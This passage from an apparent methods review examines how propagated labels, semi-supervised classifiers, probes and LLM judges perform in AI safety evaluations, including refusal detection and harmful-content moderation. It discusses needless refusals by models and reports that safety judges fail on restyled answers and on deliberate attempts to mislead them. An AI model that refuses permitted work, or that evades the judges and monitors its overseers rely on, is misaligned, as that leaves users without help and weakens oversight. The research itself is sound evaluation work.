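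The evidence for this is weak. It consists of two-dimensional plots, with one published example from Llama 3.2 1B, and no probe accuracy is reported for aligned models on PRISM. The distance between centers is a poor guide to that accuracy, since on the standard data sets alignment moved the centers apart but changed probe accuracy by less than 3 points in most cases. A probe might therefore still detect the PRISM preferences in an aligned model. Training a separate probe on each model before and after alignment, with the same 500 labels, would show whether it can.

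Independent research suggests fine-tuning can make models represent some groups less well. In every model family tested in *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), fine-tuning on survey answers made the models match one Nigerian persona less well. For the Qwen models, the score fell from 51.52 to 37.59. The study measured the models' answers, so it doesn't show whether the information also disappeared from their activations.

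Finally, Galatolo and Beloucif tried the full method on PRISM, with people aged 18 to 24 in Africa as the target group. They trained a probe on 500 of the group's judgements and used it to label about 27,000 pairs from the whole data set, on which they trained one model. The comparison model trained directly on all of the group's labelled pairs. They measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each model's answers and those of the answers the group had preferred, and did not use a judge. Propagation gave higher similarity in six of eight comparisons, although they report seven in the text. The largest gain was 0.058, from about 0.20 to 0.26, for Gemma 3 4B with IPO, and the other gains were at most 0.027. Answers can resemble the preferred ones in topic and style without expressing the same values, and the model with propagated labels also trained on many conversations from outside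 the group.

A single label for young people across a continent also hides a lot of disagreement. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) warns that even national averages can obscure the views of minorities. Galatolo and Beloucif point out that propagation can make this worse, because if the 500 seeds come from the most accessible or vocal members of a community, those members' preferences would become the labels for everyone else. They recommend representative sampling even for small seed sets, and checking the seeds for harmful preferences before propagating them.

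## Classifying refusals and unsafe text from small labelled sets

A safety evaluator usually wants to classify each answer, such as by whether the model refused or whether the text is harmful. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, labelled ChatGPT's responses as refusals or compliance, used a classifier to label more of them, and trained another classifier on the larger labelled set. Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, tested how much adding unlabelled text helps a classifier learn to recognize harmful prompts and responses from 200 or 2,000 labels.

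### Two classifiers for ChatGPT's refusals

Reuter and Schulze labelled 1,706 ChatGPT responses by hand. Of these, 985 answered questions from the website Quora, 700 answered requests about political figures (mostly for poems), and 21 answered prompts based on a newspaper article about political bias. They trained a BERT classifier on these labels to recognize refusals. Then they collected responses to 10,000 more Quora questions, labelled them with the classifier, and used those pseudo-labels to train a second BERT classifier to predict from the question alone whether ChatGPT would refuse it. They tested the second classifier on the hand-labelled Quora questions.

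| | Identifying refusals | Predicting refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Input | ChatGPT's response | The question alone |
| Source of training labels | People | The refusal classifier |
| Accuracy, BERT | 96.5% | 75.9% |
| Accuracy, logistic regression | 90.6% | 73.9% |
| Accuracy, random forest | 86.7% | 72.2% |
| Majority baseline | 62% | about 69% |

The baselines can be calculated from the published counts. ChatGPT complied in 1,060 of the 1,706 cases. The Quora sample had 400 sincere questions and 600 insincere ones, which were meant to shock or to state an opinion. ChatGPT complied with 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of the insincere ones.

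The 96.5% and 75.9% accuracies are for different tasks, so the drop doesn't mean that a quarter of the propagated labels were wrong. The first task is to recognise a refusal from its text, which tends to contain stock phrases. The logistic regression gave large weights to "cannot", "sorry" and "AI language model". The second is to predict a refusal from the question alone, which has no such phrases. A single word in the question can decide the outcome, as when ChatGPT refused to tell a joke about women but told one about men. ChatGPT's responses are also partly random. If it refuses a question three times in ten, the best possible prediction is that it will comply, which is wrong 30% of the time. Reuter and Schulze doubt that their classifier had reached this limit, and suggest asking each question several times and predicting the probability of a refusal.

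For an evaluator who already has the responses, the relevant figure is the classifier's 96.5% accuracy, but it may be too high for the Quora responses. It covers all the hand-labelled data, including the requests for poems, where refusals are easy to spot because they usually aren't poems. At 96.5% accuracy, about 350 of the 10,000 Quora labels would be wrong. If the classifier made all its mistakes on Quora responses, its error rate there would be about 6%, or 600 wrong labels. Reuter and Schulze don't say how they divided the hand-labelled responses between training and testing, and they don't report an audit of the 10,000 labels. They also don't compare the second classifier with one trained on human labels alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the extra labels helped.

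### What counts as a refusal

Reuter and Schulze started with two categories, refusal and compliance. After inspecting more than 2,000 responses, they concluded that the responses lie on a continuum and sorted them into eight types. Some types were too rare for a classifier to learn, so they merged them again.

| Type of response | Number | Label for training |
|---|---|---|
| Does what the prompt asks | 1,060 | Complied |
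| Rejects the request | 346 | Refused |
| Answers a related but more acceptable question | 215 | Refused |
| Contradicts an assumption in the prompt | 61 | Refused |
| Disavows the answer and then gives it | 21 | Refused |
| Urges the user to consider ethics or safety | 3 | Refused |
| Asks for more information and stops | 12 | Not used |
| Is incoherent | 3 | Not used |

Nearly half of the 646 "refusals" are therefore something other than a plain rejection. The 21 disavowed answers matter most for safety, since a disclaimer doesn't make instructions for a weapon less useful. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), a set of moderation tools and data from the Allen Institute for AI, counts a response as compliance if it refuses and then complies, or if it corrects the user's premise. Under that definition, most of the 82 responses that disavowed an answer or contradicted an assumption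 would probably be relabelled as compliance. Those 82 responses are 4.8% of the data, more than the classifier's error rate of 3.5%, so the choice of definition could affect more labels than the classifier gets wrong.

Later work hasn't settled how to categorise refusals. *Cannot or Should Not?* calls the existing categories inadequate because they often cover only requests that a model should not fulfil and omit those it cannot.

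Stock phrases are also of limited use for identifying refusals. On Rao and colleagues' test set, which contains responses from several models, a list of typical refusal phrases reached an F1 of 66.3% for refusals, compared with 92.4% for GPT-4.

A label for refusal can't replace a label for harm. Rao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Explaining the command answers the question, and declining to give instructions for violence is a mistaken refusal, but both responses are harmless. An evaluator who wants to measure needless refusals has to label refusal and harm separately.

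### Learning from altered copies

Dinută and colleagues classify harm, and they use unlabelled texts through a rule called consistency training. The classifier should give the same answer for a text and for an altered version of it, as long as the alteration keeps the meaning. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, turned this into a simple procedure for images:

1. Make a lightly altered and a heavily altered version of each unlabelled item.
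2. Classify the light version. If the most likely class has a probability above a threshold, 0.95 in most of their experiments, it becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Train the classifier to give the heavy version that same label.

The classifier trains on labelled items at the same time. The total loss is L_s + λL_u, where L_s is the usual loss on labelled items, λ sets the weight of the unlabelled ones, and

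L_u = (1/N) Σ 1[max q_i ≥ τ] × (−log p_i(ŷ_i))

Here N is the number of unlabelled items in the batch, q_i holds the class probabilities for the light version of item i, and ŷ_i is the most likely class. The bracket equals 1 if the largest probability in q_i reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise, and p_i(ŷ_i) is the probability of ŷ_i for the heavy version.

Suppose the classifier gives the light version of a prompt a 97% probability of being harmful, but the heavy version only 60%. The heavy version then adds −log 0.60 = 0.51 to the sum, and training raises its probability of being classified as harmful. If the light version had scored 90%, the prompt would have added nothing. In terms of the similarity graph, each alteration creates an artificial neighbour that is supposed to share the original's label.

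This procedure reached 88.6% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs with four labels per class. It works well for photographs partly because a flipped or shifted picture of a dog still shows a dog. Confirmation bias is a risk, as it is with other pseudo-labels.

Dinută and colleagues also tried two later methods that select pseudo-labels more carefully. For each text, MarginMatch takes the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class, and keeps a moving average of this margin over the rounds of training. If a text's margins for "harmful" were −2, −1 and 4, their simple average would be only about 0.3, so the method can reject the text even though the latest prediction is confident. MultiMatch gives the classifier three output layers, and each layer learns from pseudo-labels that the other two produce. It also uses some texts on which only one of those two has a stable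 prediction.

### An alteration that teaches the wrong label

Changing a few words can turn a harmless text into a harmful one. For example, the classifier might give the photography question "How do I shoot my neighbour's portrait at night?" a 97% probability of being harmless, so "harmless" becomes its pseudo-label. If the alteration then shortens "my neighbour's portrait" to "my neighbour", the classifier is still trained to label "How do I shoot my neighbour at night?" as harmless.

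| Classifier's output for the altered question | Probability of "harmless" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, which is correct | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Harmless, which is wrong | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Training therefore penalizes the correct answer and pushes the classifier towards treating a request for help with a shooting as safe. The confidence threshold doesn't prevent this, because the prediction for the original question was right and the error came from altering the question afterwards.

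*Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023), a survey of methods for altering text, attributes the difficulty to text being made of discrete units, so it can't be changed slightly the way an image can be rotated. How often the label changes depends on the method. In *A Comprehensive Study on NLP Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, Jahan, Oussalah and colleagues (2024) found that backtranslation, which translates a text into another language and back, changed the correct label in 0.3% to 1.5% of cases. Replacing words with substitutes proposed by BERT changed it in more than 6%. At these rates, 77,000 unlabelled texts would have about 230 to 1,150 wrong targets with backtranslation and over 4,600 with the BERT substitutes.

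Even backtranslation can make a classifier worse when a text's offensiveness depends on a few words. In *Noisy Self-Training with Data Augmentations for Offensive and Hate Speech Detection Tasks*, Leite, Scarton and Silva (2023) trained five classifiers on two offensive-language datasets, adding conf ​ident pseudo-labels for tweets from a pool of about 365,000. This raised F1, averaged over the two classes, by up to 1.5 points. Also adding an altered copy of each selected tweet, with the same label, gave lower scores than leaving the copies out. This was true of all three kinds of alteration they tried, including backtranslation. They attribute the lower scores to offensive language's dependence on specific keywords.

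An alteration that changes the correct label can still be useful if someone changes the label too. In *FlipDA* (2021), researchers made minimal edits by hand to reverse the labels of training texts, and gave the edited texts their new labels. This improved results on three language tasks by up to 10 points, while edits that kept the label brought only minor gains. The two questions about the neighbour would make a good pair of training examples if the second were labelled "harmful".

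Dinută and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with alterations designed for safety text. They used two small language models without safety training to find words that might have a harmful connotation, replace them with alternatives that keep the same malicious intent, and lightly paraphrase the rest. This makes sense for harmful prompts, but they also applied the procedure to harmless ones, where a model looking for malicious intent in "kill a Python process" might add some. They don't report how often either their alterations or backtranslation changed the correct label.

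### How much the unlabelled texts added

Dinută and colleagues used DeBERTa, a language model with about 180 million parameters, as their classifier. The texts come from WildGuardMix, Rao and colleagues' data set. After filtering, the training part contained 77,013 prompts and 34,038 prompt-response pairs. Dinută and colleagues kept the labels of 200 or 2,000 texts, half of them harmful, and treated the rest as unlabelled. The table shows F1 for the harmful class on WildGuard's own test set, averaged over three random choices of labelled texts. The ranges cover FixMatch, MarginMatch and MultiMatch.

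| F1 (%) | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| 200 labels alone | 74.8 | 58.6 |
| With unlabelled texts, backtranslation | 74.6–78.0 | 61.0–61.1 |
| With unlabelled texts, safety-specific alterations | 78.3–79.5 | 58.8–60.7 |
| 2,000 labels alone | 82.8 | 68.9 |
| With unlabelled texts, backtranslation | 83.6–84.6 | 68.6–70.9 |
| With unlabelled texts, safety-specific alterations | 85.4–85.6 | 69.1–70.4 |
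| All labels | 87.0 | 72.1 |

With 200 labels, adding unlabelled texts changed F1 by −0.2 to +4.7 points for prompts and +0.2 to +2.5 for responses. With 2,000 labels, the changes were +0.8 to +2.8 points for prompts and −0.3 to +2.0 for responses. Going from 200 to 2,000 labels without any unlabelled texts helped much more, adding 8.0 points for prompts and 10.3 for responses. At one minute per response, a person could add the 1,800 labels in 30 hours, which is a better use of effort than applying any of the three algorithms.

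With 2,000 labels, the case for using unlabelled texts is stronger for prompts. The best result, 85.6%, closes two thirds of the gap between the score with 2,000 labels alone and the score with all 77,013. In the table, the labels beyond the first 2,000 still added 4.2 points for prompts and 3.2 for responses, although Dinută and colleagues say their classifier plateaus at around 2,000.

The lower scores for responses don't show that responses are harder to classify. Harmful prompts make up 46% of the test set before filtering, and harmful responses only 17%, so a rule that marks everything as harmful would have an F1 of about 63% for prompts and 29% for responses. With 200 labels, the classifier beats this rule by about 12 points for prompts and 30 for responses. The results for responses are also less certain because there are only about 300 harmful ones. If a classifier finds 60% of them,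 the margin of error on that figure is more than 5 points either way. Comparisons on the same test set are more precise, but gains of a point or two could still be due to chance.

Collecting equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts also takes more reading than the number of labels suggests when harmful outputs are rare. If 1% of outputs are harmful, an evaluator would have to read about 10,000 random outputs to find 100 harmful ones. Dinută and colleagues also set aside a labelled validation set of 8,557 prompts and 3,784 pairs, and any labels used to choose settings would add to the 200.

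### Gains that didn't carry over

Dinută and colleagues tested the same classifiers on other collections. The table shows how many points the unlabelled texts added to or removed from F1 when used with the safety-specific alterations. The prompts came from OpenAI's collection and *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), and the responses came from XSTest, a test for needless refusals, and *Aegis2.0*.

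| Change in F1 (points) | OpenAI, prompts | Aegis 2.0, prompts | XSTest, responses | Aegis 2.0, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 labels, FixMatch | +1.3 | +2.8 | +3.1 | +0.5 |
| 200 labels, MultiMatch | +5.8 | +3.0 | +0.3 | −2.8 |
| 200 labels, MarginMatch | +5.2 | +2.8 | −9.1 | −6.1 |
| 2,000 labels, FixMatch | −6.4 | +0.7 | −4.6 | +0.4 |
| 2,000 labels, MultiMatch | −7.4 | +0.7 | +3.1 | +5.1 |
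| 2,000 labels, MarginMatch | −8.0 | −0.7 | −6.9 | +0.9 |

Including the runs with backtranslation, unlabelled texts improved F1 in 22 of 24 comparisons on WildGuard's test set. On the other collections, they improved it in 14 of 24 comparisons with 200 labels and 6 of 24 with 2,000. Dinută and colleagues write that semi-supervised learning "does not seem to help" on OpenAI's prompts with more labels, which understates a loss of 6 to 8 points. They suggest this may be because the classifier is small and the unlabelled texts all came from one source. Ghosh and colleagues found that self-harm and the sexual abuse of children are poorly represented in WildGuardMix. OpenAI's collection covers both, so the extra training may have fitted the classifier more closely to a mix of topics that differs from OpenAI's.

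The paper's summary of the response results also relies on the best run. It reports gains of 7 to 8 points on XSTest and Aegis 2.0 with 200 labels, but those gains come from FixMatch with backtranslation. MarginMatch with backtranslation lost 7.8 points on XSTest and 1.9 on Aegis 2.0. An evaluator has to choose a method before seeing such scores.

The safety-specific alterations helped most on prompts with 200 labels. On Aegis 2.0, their F1 scores were 10 to 12 points higher than backtranslation's, mostly because backtranslation lowered F1 by 7 to 10 points compared with the labels alone. The safety-specific alterations raised it by only about 3. Dinută and colleagues noticed that some backtranslated texts, especially those that went through Russian, had changed completely. For responses with 200 labels, however, backtranslation did better with every algorithm on every test set. Dinută and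 colleagues attribute this to noisy output from their small language models, which sometimes paraphrased poorly.

### Which labels came from people

Three human annotators judged each item in WildGuard's test set, and the majority vote set the label. Researchers then rechecked every item where GPT-4 disagreed with that label. This biased the labels towards GPT-4, because any label the recheck reversed changed to match GPT-4's. The annotators agreed much more on whether a model had refused than on whether its response was harmful. Fleiss' kappa (like Cohen's, but for more than two annotators) was 0.72 for refusals, 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful responses.

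On the other hand, GPT-4 assigned most of the 200 and 2,000 training labels, and OpenAI's moderation service labelled some prompts from real users. Rao and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with human ones on 500 items and found agreement of 95% on refusals, 92% on harmful prompts and 82% on harmful responses. If the 82% figure holds for the sample of Dinută and colleagues, about 36 of the 200 labels for responses would differ from a human majority. Their experiment therefore tests a small set of machine-labelled seeds against human judgement, and seeds labelled carefully by people might do better.

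The other test sets were labelled in different ways. People labelled the XSTest responses. In Aegis 2.0, at least three people judged each conversation as a whole, and their majority vote also became the label of the prompt. The response in an "unsafe" conversation might still have been a proper refusal, so three language models decided whether the response was harmful. Ghosh and colleagues had chosen those models partly because they agreed with WildGuard's classifier, which makes the Aegis response labels a less independent test.

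An early 2024 version of GPT-4, given only instructions, had an F1 of 87.9% for prompts and 77.3% for responses on WildGuard's full test set. Both scores are higher than those of any classifier Dinută and colleagues trained, even with all the labels, although their filtered test set was slightly smaller. Small classifiers are still useful as safety filters, which have to check every message quickly and cheaply, but developers of such filters mostly rely on large labelled sets. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), for example, trains its filters on WildGuardMix, Aegis 2.0 and a third labelled collection.

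## How propagated labels go wrong in a safety evaluation

A propagated label can be wrong even when every seed label is correct and the method works as intended. Suppose one medical answer reads "You should not stop these tablets without asking your doctor", and another is identical except that it omits "not". An encoder may well place the two close together. If the distance between them is 0.1 and σ = 1, their edge has a weight of 0.99. A human label of "safe" on the first answer then pulls the second strongly towards "safe", although its advice is dangerous.

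### Similar wording, different consequences

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested whether similarity scores can detect hallucinations, meaning answers that contradict or go beyond a supplied document. The main score was one minus the cosine similarity between the answer's embedding and that of the closest document. Sinha averaged it with two others, which measured whether the document implies each sentence of the answer and how many of the answer's words have no close match in the document. Sinha set the cut-off so that about 95% of a set of known hallucinations scored above it. The last column shows how many faithful answers also scored above it.

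| Data set | Source of the hallucinations | Hallucinations caught (%) | Faithful answers flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8 | 0 |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5 | 50 |
| RAGTruth | Six models, including GPT-4 | 94.5 | 88 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5 | 100 |

A rule that flagged 95% of answers at random would also flag 95% of the faithful ones. By that standard, the scores were almost useless on RAGTruth and worse than chance on HaluEval. The WikiBio figure is uncertain because 92% of the dataset's 238 texts contain hallucinations, leaving only about 19 faithful ones. Swapped answers were easy to detect because they belonged to a different question. Sinha read 30 HaluEval examples and found that 87% of the hallucinations were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences from the document. An evaluator who tests a method on artificial errors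 could therefore get perfect results and still miss most real errors.

GPT-4o mini, used as a judge that read both the document and the answer, did much better than the similarity scores. It flagged 7% of the faithful HaluEval answers, but caught only 67% of the hallucinations. Sinha estimates that the similarity scores, with a cut-off that caught the same share of hallucinations, would flag about 78% of faithful answers. The judge cost about $0.02 for 200 answers, which would come to $30 for 300,000. When a label can depend on one word, paying for a judge to read every output is the better choice, although this one missed a third of the hallucinations.

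Sinha's experiment tested only fixed scores of closeness to a document, so it does not establish Sinha's conclusion that such errors cannot be detected from embeddings. It did not test a classifier that learns from labelled embeddings which differences matter. Ricco and colleagues' classifier does learn this, but its main test used questions where correct and wrong answers usually contain different names. Nobody has shown that it would also detect a missing "not".

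Activations may contain more of the relevant information than the words do. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained linear probes on XSTest prompts, which use the same alarming words in harmless and harmful requests. The best text-only classifier had an AUROC of 72.8%, compared with 87.8% to 93.1% for probes on four models. On prompts from another collection, OR-Bench, the probes had a smaller advantage, with AUROCs of 66.9% to 84.0% compared with 64.0% for the text classifier. These results are for prompts, and a single changed step in a long answer may be harder to detect.

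### One wrong seed and a cluster of 400

Suppose a collection of 10,000 outputs contains 1,000 unsafe ones, and 400 of those encourage users to stop taking their medication. These 400 form a tight cluster with a single seed, which an annotator mislabels as safe. Propagation then labels the whole cluster safe. The table compares this with 400 errors scattered at random across the collection, assuming all other labels are correct.

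| | One mislabelled cluster | 400 scattered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 96% |
| Unsafe outputs found | 600 of 1,000 | about 960 of 1,000 |
| Safe outputs marked unsafe | 0 | about 360 |
| Medication answers found | 0 of 400 | about 384 of 400 |

The scattered errors waste time on false alarms, but someone who reads the outputs marked unsafe will still learn that the model gives bad advice about medication. If the cluster containing that advice is labelled safe, the same reader will never see an example of it.

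Grouped errors also make the result vary more by chance. If the 10,000 outputs form 25 clusters of 400 with one seed each, and annotators have a 4% chance of getting each seed wrong, the expected number of wrong labels is 400. But there is a 36% chance of no wrong labels and a 26% chance of 800 or more. With scattered errors at the same rate, the number would nearly always fall between 350 and 450.

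*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which have no consistent direction, from systematic errors, which follow a predictable pattern. Random errors harm classifiers much less. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) gave 70% of the articles in a news collection a random wrong label, and a BERT classifier trained on them lost only about 10% in accuracy. With four classes, the correct label was still the most common one for each kind of article, at 30% compared with 23% for each wrong label. In a collection of Hausa news, the labels came from keyword rules, such as one that treated any mention of an African country as a sign that the topic was Africa. About half of those labels were wrong, and accuracy was up to 35% lower than with human labels. The Hausa collection is also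 much smaller, which may explain part of the difference.

More recently, Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, used two versions of Qwen 2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to label texts. They then trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on those labels. On film reviews, accuracy was less than one point lower than after training on the data set's own labels. The table shows two harder tasks, classifying political statements by stance and separating hate speech from merely offensive tweets. F1 is averaged over all classes, and "stable" is the share of predictions that stayed the same across five training runs.

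| Source of training labels | Politics: accuracy / F1 / stable (%) | Tweets: accuracy / F1 / stable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 83.6 / 79.4 / 82.0 | 91.1 / 75.2 / 88.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 66.0 / 41.9 / 50.0 | 86.9 / 65.2 / 47.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 71.5 / 60.6 / 30.5 | 83.9 / 56.5 / 77.5 |
| Qwen 7B, original labels where its answers varied | 81.6 / 78.0 / 81.5 | 89.2 / 74.1 / 77.2 |

F1 fell more than accuracy because the errors were concentrated in the minority classes. Lu and Smith checked the errors by hand and found that Qwen and the classifiers trained on its labels did worst on the same minority classes. In a safety evaluation, the minority class is usually the unsafe one. The larger labeller wasn't reliably better, and for the political statements, the classifiers trained on its labels differed more in their predictions. The stability figures need some caution because, with the 3B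 labels, the reported accuracy on political statements didn't vary at all between runs, which is hard to reconcile with half the predictions changing.

More labels of the same kind don't solve the problem. Let P be the true probabilities of the labels for a text, P_S those of the labeller, and P̂ those of the trained classifier. The expected error is then approximately

KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

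where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and E is an average over training samples. A larger training set reduces the second term, but leaves the first, the labeller's own bias, unchanged. This fits the learning curves, which flattened earlier with Qwen's labels than with the original ones.

Lu and Smith tried two remedies. They replaced the labels that Qwen was least certain about with original ones, but this hardly helped, and accuracy on the tweets fell to 81.6%. They also asked Qwen several times with different examples in the prompt and replaced the labels that changed. This worked much better, as the last row of the table shows, but part of the gain comes from having more correct labels, and the predictions for the tweets didn't become more stable.

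The equivalent remedy in the medication example is to label more than one output per cluster. If annotators make independent mistakes on 4% of seeds, the chance that most of three seeds are mislabeled is only about 0.5%. But someone who misunderstands the instructions can mislabel all three in the same way, so a different person should label each seed. Someone other than the annotators should also check the audit sample, because an auditor who makes the same mistake won't notice the error. A random sample of 100 outputs has a 98% chance of including at least one of the 400 medication answers, but only a 33% chance of including at least one output from a cluster of 40.

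### Labels that don't fit another model, style or language

Evaluators often want to reuse a classifier or a judge on outputs from a new model, where it may make more errors. Most published tests of this involve safety judges, but the problem is the same for a classifier fitted to a few hundred seeds. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers in different styles. Human annotators gave almost all the rewritten answers the same labels as before. But when the answers read like stories, a judge from the HarmBench project missed 36% of the unsafe ones, up from 12%. WildGuard's judge missed 12%, up from 2%, while Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer than before. Each rate comes from only 50 unsafe answers, so WildGuard's increase represents five answers. Rewriting the answers with bullet points made little difference. Deliberate attempts to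 mislead a judge cause more errors, and under one such attempt a judge that had done well on the original answers missed every unsafe one.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger test, on 6,642 human-labelled outputs from four models given harmful requests, often in a form designed to get past their safeguards. Four specialized automatic judges did only slightly better than guessing on a balanced part of this data. For plain harmful requests, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of the outputs from a Llama model and 58% of those from a Gemma model. But people labelled only outputs that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and they found just 22% of these harmful. The sample therefore leaves out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The results show that judges are poor at checking outputs that another judge has flagged, but don't imply that they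 are close to chance on a whole collection.

Judges can also react to details that have nothing to do with harm. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), adding an apology to an answer shifted the preferences of five of eleven judges by more than 10%. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded the judges' safety policy without changing its meaning. This changed up to 7.6% of verdicts beyond a judge's normal variation, with the largest effect on a Gemini Flash model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge tested, showed no such effect, although about 6% of its verdicts changed when it judged the same input again.

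Classifiers that use activations can lose even more accuracy on new data. According to *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes that were about 99% accurate on data like their training set detected only 7.5% to 34% of the harmful requests in two other collections. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a detector built for a Gemma model scored 0.97 out of 1 on that model, 0.82 on a Llama model and 0.54 on a Qwen model.

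For *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), native speakers translated 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion and health into twelve South Asian languages. GPT-4o labeled the answers of ten models as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. Answers to the same prompt got the same label in all twelve languages only 12.8% of the time. Agreement between any two languages could be much higher, because this figure requires all twelve labels to match. If each answer had an independent 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all twelve would match about 12% of the time. The disagreement also includes both real differences between the answers and mistakes by GPT-4o. Even so, a label on an English answer is weak evidence about the answer in Odia, and an evaluator needs seeds in both languages.

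The most encouraging result is that the probes still worked on successors of the same model. Tsatsos applied them, without retraining, to a chat version of each base model and a version trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −1.1 to +2.7 points on XSTest and −1.5 to +5.3 on OR-Bench. The probe scores a prompt by its position along one direction, so changes at right angles to that direction don't affect the score.

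However, the cut-off didn't transfer between data sets. One that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Part of the collapse in *False Sense of Security* may have the same cause, since a probe can rank new texts fairly well and still put nearly all of them on one side of an old cut-off. An evaluator who reuses a probe on a model's successor should therefore label a fresh sample and set a new cut-off before deciding that the probe no longer works, although a new cut-off doesn't fix a poor ranking. At their default cut-off, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't.

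### When people disagree about what is unsafe

Sometimes no label is clearly right. In *IndicSafe*, bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of GPT-4o's labels, and Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o and the humans was 0.64. Kappa is calculated as

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of matching labels and p_e the share expected by chance. If both sides used the four labels about as often as GPT-4o did in the full data set, p_e would be 0.34, and a kappa of 0.64 would mean that about 76% of labels matched. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.67, or about 78%. GPT-4o therefore agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed among themselves, and no propagation method could do much better by this measure.

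Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute many of the mismatches to borderline cases, because kappa rises when near misses, such as "ambiguous" for "unsafe", count as partial agreement. The rise is only 0.03, to 0.67, which is weak support. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* has more direct evidence on borderline cases. Two raters labelled 240 responses and discussed every disagreement, but 108 responses were still labelled ambiguous or partly harmful. The sample deliberately included many hard cases, so the share would be lower in an ordinary collection.

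Propagation can hide disagreement among readers about whether outputs are safe. Suppose that 60% of readers would call the outputs in a cluster unsafe. If one reader labels one seed, every output in the cluster gets that label, and the results don't show that readers are divided. If five readers each label one output, there is a 91% chance that they don't all give the same label.

Asking a narrower question is an older way to reduce disagreement. For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) collected more than 7,000 human judgements on whether a response fulfilled an unsafe request. A response counted as fulfilment if it contained substantial content that helped with the request, even if it began with a refusal or a warning. Small language models trained on these judgements reached over 80% agreement with people. Rao and colleagues' annotators also agreed more about refusals than about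 harm.

A narrow definition can't settle which requests a model should refuse. Xie and colleagues point out that hate speech can be a crime in Germany but often has constitutional protection in the United States, and that some developers want their models to give legal advice while others don't. They divided unsafe requests into 44 categories so that users can ignore the categories they consider acceptable. An evaluator using propagated labels can give readers the same choice by reporting each category separately.

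Labelling errors can come from ambiguity in the task or from the labeller, and only the second kind is a reason to look for a better labeller. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates the two, using a small human annotation test to estimate how ambiguous the task is.

### Leaving doubtful outputs unlabelled

A propagation method can abstain, leaving an output unlabelled or passing it to a person or a stronger model. Mallinar, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Bootstrapping Conversational Agents With Weak Supervision*, used an abstention rule when finding customer messages with a particular purpose, such as scheduling a call. A search returned 100 messages, and a user labelled ten of them, chosen from the top, middle and bottom of the results. If more than 60% of the ten had the same label, the other 90 messages got that label too. Otherwise, those 90 stayed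 unlabelled.

Participants labelled about 79 messages per task, and propagation raised the number of labelled messages to about 402. A classifier trained on this larger set was 96.3% accurate, but only 19% of the messages it picked out belonged to the wanted class (precision), and it found only 15% of that class (recall). The reported figures imply that 2% to 3% of the test messages were in the class, so always answering "no" would have been more accurate. Without propagation, the participants' labels gave a lower precision of 4.6% but a higher recall of 30%.

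The rule also offers little protection against rare failures. If 10 of 100 similar outputs are unsafe, a random sample of ten will contain at least seven safe ones about 99% of the time. The other 90 outputs then get the label "safe", including around nine that are unsafe.

In *Semantic Labeling for Third-Party Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, Nour Eldin, Sellami and colleagues (2026) give each new question in a security questionnaire the most common label among its nearest labelled neighbours. If no label gets at least two votes, a language model labels the question instead. When they extended labels to questions based on a different security standard, the method used no language model, so apparently some label always got at least two votes. An LLM judge rated the correctness of the propagated labels at 1.8 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for labels that a language model had written directly.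 In a test on another pair of standards, human raters found a smaller gap, with scores of 3.74 for propagated labels and 4.53 for directly written ones.

This rule would never abstain when sorting outputs into safe and unsafe, because with two labels and three or more neighbours, one label always gets at least two votes. It also ignores distance, so an output unlike anything the annotators have read still gets a label from the nearest seeds. A rule that also abstains when the nearest seed is far away would catch some outputs in a new language or from a very different model. Abstention can also catch disagreement between annotators if several of them have labelled seeds in the same neighbourhood.

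Abstaining when an output's neighbours disagree or are far away doesn't catch the missing "not" in the medical answer, because the neighbours are very close and all labelled "safe". It misses a cluster whose only seed has the wrong label for the same reason. Using several judges and abstaining when they disagree doesn't solve this either. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong, and when three of them had misjudged an output, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time. To find such errors, people have to read a random sample of the outputs that the method labelled with confidence.

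## Estimating a failure rate from propagated labels

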